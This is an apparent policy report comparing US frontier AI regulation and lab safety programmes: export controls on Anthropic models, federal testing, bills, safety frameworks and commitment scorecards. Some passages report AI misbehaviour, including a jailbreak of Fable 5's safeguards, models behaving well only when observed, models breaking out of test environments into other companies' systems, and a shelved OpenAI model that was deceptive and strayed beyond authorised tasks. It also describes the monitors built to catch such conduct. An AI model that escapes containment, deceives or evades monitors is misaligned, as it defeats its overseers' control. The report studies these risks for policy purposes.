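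The legal basis for the order was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

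The dispute was over a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, criticised the letter for giving no specific details of the security concern and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, though the company had an obvious interest in that finding. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

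The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security problems proactively, DW reports, citing a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters. Anthropic says its commitments to the government include earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards.

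A cabinet secretary has, in effect, taken a leading commercial model off the market with one letter, so it is hard to argue that the United States has no AI regulation. But the episode reflects poorly on how that regulation works. Kessler told the committee that such letters do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that apply to all of them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes an "ad hoc regulatory environment" and adds that OpenAI had just limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

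A company in this position has reason to fear the government but cannot look up in advance what it must do. Chinese experts who complain that America lacks a basic framework could fairly cite the Fable 5 episode as evidence, and so could Americans who disagree with them.

### Federal testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the two older ones to fit the administration's priorities. OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which reprints the official announcement, describes the work as pre-deployment evaluation and research into the security of frontier AI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says that every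 major American frontier lab is taking part, although Meta was not among the five.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that point, some of them on models that no lab had yet released. A Chinese expert who looked only for statutes would miss this substantial body of government testing. Its weakness is that a lab can decline to sign. The announcement also came a day after reports that the White House was considering some form of clearance for new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The three new signatories may have been responding partly to that prospect.

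The think tank Third Way reports wide agreement across the political spectrum that CAISI has too few staff and too little money. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that testing should be compulsory, as it is for other products that can endanger the public.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, created a separate process for AI models that are good at hacking. It tells several departments to develop a classified way of measuring this ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

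The order deals with cyber capabilities and sets up no comparable process for models that might help someone make a biological weapon, or for loss of control. The 30-day period also ends with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* found that even the tougher draft of May had ruled this out.

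The administration finalized the details of the tests at the start of August. A White House official would not immediately explain what the tests measure or how the government will report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to a meeting about the tests. In September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

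Some of this should stay secret, because a public list of the hacking tasks that worry the National Security Agency would help attackers, and labs could train their models to do badly on a known test. But secrecy also makes the testing hard to use as an answer to Chinese sceptics, who have to take its quality on trust. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 paper from the Federation of American Scientists on how to strengthen the order, similarly objects to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

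Testing is legally voluntary, but the labs have reason to cooperate. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next lab come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau can restrict a model if its developer avoids the voluntary route. The Commerce Department contains both CAISI, which tests models by agreement, and Kessler's bureau, which can restrict them by letter. When the committee asked who in the department assesses the risks, Kessler named CAISI. A lab might cooperate with the testers to stay on good terms with the department, or it might hesitate to show them a problem that could lead to another letter.

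### Bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would replace these arrangements with a statute, but none had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would create federal duties for frontier developers and covers workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, it would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

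The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan's office published in July, is considerably tougher. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost about $30 million. The federal attorney general would enforce the law alongside any state attorneys general who chose to take part. The bill also relies on outside verification organisations and requires a yearly report to Congress on whether they are independent of the AI industry. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the bill's most important provision on who can stop a model: the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's activities if a catastrophic risk were imminent.

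The Senate draft that Stan described also includes a power to block unsafe models. The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to the magazine Reason, it would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI systems that are far more capable than humans or have certain "precursor" traits.

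American experts can cite these bills to show that members of both parties take the risks seriously. But the bills are not evidence that American AI is already regulated, and they may even support the view that it isn't. Negotiators would have little need to draft a new power to block dangerous models if existing law already gave an agency that power.

### What preemption would remove

The president cannot override state AI laws by executive order. The task force he set up in December 2025 to challenge them has to persuade a court, while Congress could override them with an ordinary statute. If Congress did this to the state frontier laws without replacing them, American labs would lose their clearest legal duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. The duties to report incidents and the Illinois audits would also end. Consumer protection law, criminal law, the export controls and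 the labs' agreements with CAISI would remain, since the agreements do not depend on the states.

The timing of a federal override matters because two of the three state laws have not taken effect. A three-year override passed in early 2027 would last until 2030. If it covered the Illinois audits, which are due to begin in 2028, no audit would take place before 2030 unless the federal law required one.

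The case for a single national law is reasonable. Frontier models reach every state at once, and the intelligence agencies know things about cyber threats that state attorneys general do not. A federal statute with daily fines and an emergency power would protect the public more than three state laws with small penalties. But preempting state laws in exchange for weak federal duties would be a mistake, and the states could not fix it until the preemption ended. It would also weaken the American reply to Chinese experts, because state law is the part of that reply closest to what they consider a binding rule.

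### Who can stop a release

American experts are right that their country regulates AI. California can fine a lab that breaks its own safety framework, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can force a model offline. But Washington has no general system for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. None of the three state frontier laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, and the June executive order expressly avoids creating such a requirement.

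Anthropic thinks the government should have the power to block unsafe releases. It objected to the Fable 5 order on the grounds that such a power should come from a statute, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has just had its product switched off, so it has its own reasons for wanting clearer rules, but on this point it agrees with many of the Chinese critics.

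Export controls are a poor substitute because they depend on who uses a model, not on how dangerous it is. Suppose a lab built a model that could help an amateur grow a pathogen, and the lab had published a framework with weak limits and kept to it. CAISI could test the model only if the lab agreed, and the National Security Agency would be looking for hacking ability. The Commerce Department could require a licence for foreign users. In June that requirement was enough to shut down Fable 5 everywhere, because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. But a lab with a reliable nationality check could keep selling the model to Americans. To stop it, officials would have to persuade the company, try an untested reading of some older emergency law, or wait for Congress.

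## What the voluntary safety programmes of American labs consist of

No American authority has to approve a frontier model before its release, so the decision rests mainly with the developer. The leading labs decide under their own safety frameworks and pay for the testing, security and monitoring those frameworks call for. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. No federal statute requires any of this work, and some of it goes well beyond what the states require.

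### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. For each of four capability thresholds, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

One threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic already applies the safeguards for this threshold, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic (2026) describes several layers of protection in plans dating from October 2024. The company vets customers who need looser restrictions. Classifiers check each request, and also check the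 model's answer as it is being written so that they can cut it off. A slower check follows, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff also look for new jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards, and retrain the classifiers to catch them.

A stricter threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few hundred experts worldwide who know how to develop such weapons. Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 safeguards to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting these threats early. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, including security that can stop most hacking by the most capable states.

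Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful lab stopped while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The current version promises a delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor in building a highly capable model, or when all its competitors have shown that they can contain the risks and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

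The policy also covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets. Such a system might sabotage the company's work, for example by manipulating the training of its successors. Anthropic plans to describe its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining danger in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

The remaining threshold is for AI that can do AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since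 February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The plans for this threshold are the most demanding in the policy. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also promises an outside review of its Risk Report.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can appoint directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being risky anyway.

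### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

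Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High biological capability could help a novice create a known biological threat, while one with Critical capability could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. For self-improvement, High means the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would, and Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

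OpenAI does not wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Staff regularly test models for signs that they are nearing a level. Before releasing a model that has reached one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a company governance body must approve it. This review also applies to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up or automate AI research.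 The framework also recommends how securely to protect a model's weights at each level.

| Risk | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | One threshold |
| Cyber attack | None | High and Critical | One threshold |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two thresholds |
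| AI acting against its operators | One threshold | Under study, no threshold | Exploratory thresholds |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | None | None | One threshold |

The differences matter because no outside body sets a minimum. A government writing one set of rules for all three companies would be unlikely to leave out cyber attacks for one of them. All three frameworks also depend on each company's judgments about itself, such as whether help with a weapon is "significant" or a safety case is adequate.

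A state attorney general cannot necessarily enforce these documents. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. A lab could probably drop those extra practices legally, as long as it did not mislead anyone about it.

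### From testing to release: Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's employees work with new models before outsiders do, so the first safety decision comes well before a public release such as that of Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review before a model goes into internal use, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments for training and testing), reviews of code changes, and automated monitoring of what models do inside the company.

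Capability tests show whether a model is near a threshold. For biological weapons, a common method is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Testers have to get the best performance they can out of the model, because a determined attacker would do the same. But in a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

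Misalignment, where a model has goals its developers did not intend, is even harder to test for because the model may behave well only when it detects that it is being observed. Anthropic looks for misalignment by studying its models' behaviour and internal workings. It also tests its methods by deliberately training flaws into models and checking whether its auditors notice.

In red-teaming, people test safeguards by trying to defeat them. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks through bug bounties and has built an automated system to look for them. It compared the system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The goal, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to match or beat everything hundreds of bounty hunters could find. In October Anthropic declared the goal met, nearly three months early. It both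 set the target and judged the result. Testing before release also misses weaknesses; Amazon researchers, for example, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch.

The August Risk Report devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment in Mythos 5 and a second model, identified only as "Model 2". Its argument rests on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned in everything they do without Anthropic knowing. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its confidence therefore comes mostly from believing that the models are not misaligned in this way, and much less from its ability to contain them if they are.

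Anthropic also lists reasons its assessment might be wrong. For example, models may detect tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic had Claude review the assessment too, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent, since Claude is the family of models being assessed.

Anthropic does not have to finish a Risk Report before each release, and this one came two months after Mythos 5. But when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it must publish a shorter analysis of that model's risks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of all or part of a full report. Otherwise, Anthropic must get one only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need.

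Outsiders, including CAISI, see some of this work. In September Anthropic said it would also give independent evaluators permanent access to the company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to check safety practices and report incidents.

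METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried something similar in October, reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI itself (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold for automated research, but the threshold covers capabilities in general and compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR's estimate therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

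Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from METR's account. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they cannot see, but that is better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

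Monitoring continues after release. In September Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts that had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026). Labs also monitor the models themselves. After models broke out of their test environments and into other companies' systems in 2026, OpenAI introduced tools that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if the teams have not resolved the alert by then. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic built a system that blocks anything resembling an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

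### Decisions that cost the companies something

A test matters only if a bad result can change what the company does. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos Preview, that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The company chose to offer the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic's framework did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, because none of the four thresholds concerns cyber attacks. The policy lets the company hold back a model whenever it sees fit, as Anthropic had made explicit in a revision on 2 April. The restriction meant forgoing general sales of its best model for about two months, until Fable 5 came out in June. It also benefited the company. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used Mythos Preview as proof that AI models are now tools of national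 strategic importance and that governments must act, and having a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have found a way to sell it sooner.

OpenAI made a comparable decision in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed the company by at least several weeks in a market where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few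 months apart.

OpenAI does not track deception as a category under its April 2025 framework, and Anthropic has no threshold for cyber attacks. Both companies went further than those documents required when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This is good evidence that their safety staff have real influence, but it also makes the published frameworks an unreliable guide to what a lab will do. A state official with the power to enforce every word of them could not have forced Anthropic's decision and would have had trouble forcing OpenAI's.

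On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if not satisfied by January.

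Amodei also proposed that any lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, which is much less demanding for the company.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after it had raised $81 billion in a record stock market launch. Investors may have been rewarding caution, or they may have been responding to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. One day's rise is not enough to tell which.

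### Staff, money and computing power

Outsiders know little about how much the labs spend on safety. The most useful recent figures are about Anthropic, and the company supplied all of them.

| Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| About 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work, 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic, as reported by EconoTimes |
| Dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow | Amodei, as reported by Nolan |
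| About 150 product engineers moved to security work from April 2026 | Anthropic, as reported by Fortune |

The 6% figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It covers one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. AI-driven research and development took about 12% that week. Computing power is a poor measure of effort in this field, because a team that examines a model's inner workings or prepares for misuse may need many good researchers and relatively few chips. The 6% may therefore understate the safety effort of a company that describes AI as a possible catastrophe. No other leading lab seems to have published a comparable figure.

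The staff numbers are also hard to interpret. Moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, away from building models is a serious step for any lab. But outsiders don't know how many people already worked on safety or how many build models, so they can't work out what share of these staff now work on safety. Some of the new security work would also make commercial sense for a lab with no interest in safety, because it protects the model weights, the company's most valuable product, from theft.

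The largest gap in these accounts is that none includes a safety budget in dollars, though one would be difficult to define. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens is clearly a safety cost, but work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both alignment research and product development, so a lab could count it either way.

Published research gives outsiders more to examine. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

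Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still build a much more capable model. Kaplan still calls OpenAI's publication a valuable contribution, since labs rarely share such data.

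### xAI and Meta

Chinese sceptics could fairly object that Anthropic is an unusually favourable example. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have also published frameworks, but theirs have had more obvious gaps.

Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, and not to release any that would significantly help with one. The framework set no threshold for loss of control, a large omission for a company trying to build AI more capable than people.

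xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 covered both misuse and loss of control, and set numerical limits where other labs mostly use descriptions. An xAI model was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as ones about biological weapons. It was also to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgment about "significant" help. Unfortunately, a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. MASK also shows little about whether a model would resist its operators. The company had released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, and published one only the following month.

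The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, graded the companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+, Google DeepMind C, and xAI and Meta D. The institute grades strictly and has its own views, and its grades are a year old. xAI has since agreed to government testing, while Meta was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. Even so, the claim that American labs take safety seriously is much truer of some labs than of others, and an American who makes it to a Chinese counterpart should name the labs.

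### Why labs do this without being told to

Many people at these companies believe that the technology they are building could be extremely dangerous. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. These beliefs affect decisions partly because researchers with rare skills can leave, so a lab that neglected safety would lose some of the people it most needs. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

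*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how recruitment can spread good practice between companies. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and sees a similar effect with customers and the media. The strategy is Amodei's own, so this account of its success needs some discounting, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require rival executives to share Anthropic's fears.

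Customers have more ordinary reasons to care. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems needs to know that the agent will stay within its instructions. Liability also matters, because a lab that skipped tests its competitors routinely run would find it harder to defend itself in court after a disaster. These motives are strongest for harms that a customer would notice or a victim could trace to a product, and weaker for a catastrophe so large that the lab could never pay for the damage.

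Reputation can also make a lab overconfident. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively and even to challenge the American government. Employees who believe the world is safer with their company in front can justify almost anything that keeps it there. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more generous and credits the company with bold decisions that required substantial sacrifice, but still considers its safety culture inadequate for the problem.

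Labs also hope to influence later law, and they have had some success. GovAI finds that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the European Union's AI Act. A lab whose own practices become law has little new to do, while its less careful competitors have to catch up. By Amodei's account, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before a White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. Anthropic also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

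## Whether voluntary safety commitments hold

A lab that writes its own safety rules can also change them. Chinese sceptics see this as the main weakness of the American approach, and many Americans agree. The labs reply that they can improve a company policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and that they already do more than any law in force requires. The first commitments date from 2023, so there is now enough of a record to test both arguments.

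### The complaint and the labs' defence

A company that breaks a voluntary promise usually faces no penalty, and often nobody checks whether the promise was kept. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that a company can do only part of what it promised, or do it in a way that outsiders cannot verify. Its announcement may still lead the public to think that something has changed.

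Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how easily a lab can change a voluntary commitment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish the new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed, but nobody outside the company's governing bodies has a say. By comparison, California's legislature cannot weaken SB 53 without a public vote.

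Anthropic concedes in the same policy that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether those arguments were good enough. It mentions national regulation as one way to do this.

The labs' best argument is that they can update voluntary commitments faster than governments can bring laws into force. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were clarifications, but in April the company gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it will not take effect until January 2027.

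OpenAI has also gone well beyond the law. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company expanded within weeks of a serious incident that summer. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. No American law requires anything like this, and a legislature could hardly have specified it in advance. OpenAI also intends to develop safety standards with other frontier labs, with or without the government's support.

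But the argument about speed is only a reason to keep technical detail out of statutes. Congress could require adequate monitoring and let an agency decide what counts as adequate, roughly as American law does for aircraft and medicines. A company can also weaken a policy as quickly as it can improve one, so it matters a lot whether revisions have made the policies stronger or weaker.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

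In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting model weights, and sharing information about risks with governments and each other. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the promises, so they formally remain in effect.

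Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two members of the team separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Their answers matched about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

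The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Chinese complaint is mostly about frontier labs, so the 74% average is the fairer one to judge it by.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but the average cannot be that high if 11 companies scored zero and none of the others met more than two of the three criteria.) Some of the companies that scored zero may protect their weights without disclosing it. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish anything, and a careful lab has good reason not to describe its security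 in detail.

Some of the high scores mean equally little. The companies averaged 92% on watermarking, partly because half of them made no audio or images and so passed automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit on a more demanding question, whether a company shares non-public information about its models with the government.

The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything, because a lab that tested its models would score well whether it had already planned to or started because of the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly so that outsiders can see what they did differently, but the White House never asked for such a report.

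Evidence on the Seoul commitments of May 2024 is more limited. The easiest commitment to check was each company's promise to publish a safety framework. CSIS counts 20 signatories, and GovAI counted 12 companies with such frameworks in March 2026, so at least eight signatories apparently had none.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary on the 2025 AI conference in Shanghai, describes compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide and reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made very similar commitments in China in December 2024, but DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed them the following summer. Unkept promises are therefore a problem in both countries, although Chinese companies must also follow binding rules.

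### The AI Safety Index

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded the companies. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the results.

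The experts also received a summary of Chinese AI regulation, because the institute wanted them to judge Chinese companies in light of the rules they work under, not simply mark them down for lacking the public policy documents that American labs produce.

| Company | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- |
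| OpenAI | US | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | US | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- (0.88) | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | D | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, which supports the American claim that their labs do more. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, including Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI. Individual scores vary widely, however, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

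Z.ai and Alibaba also beat Meta and xAI on "current harms", which includes safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy and incident handling. Chinese regulators focus more on these areas than on plans for catastrophic risk. The institute thinks Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings owe more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own leadership, and criticises them for leaving catastrophic risk entirely to the government. A Chinese official might well reply that companies are supposed to follow the regulator.

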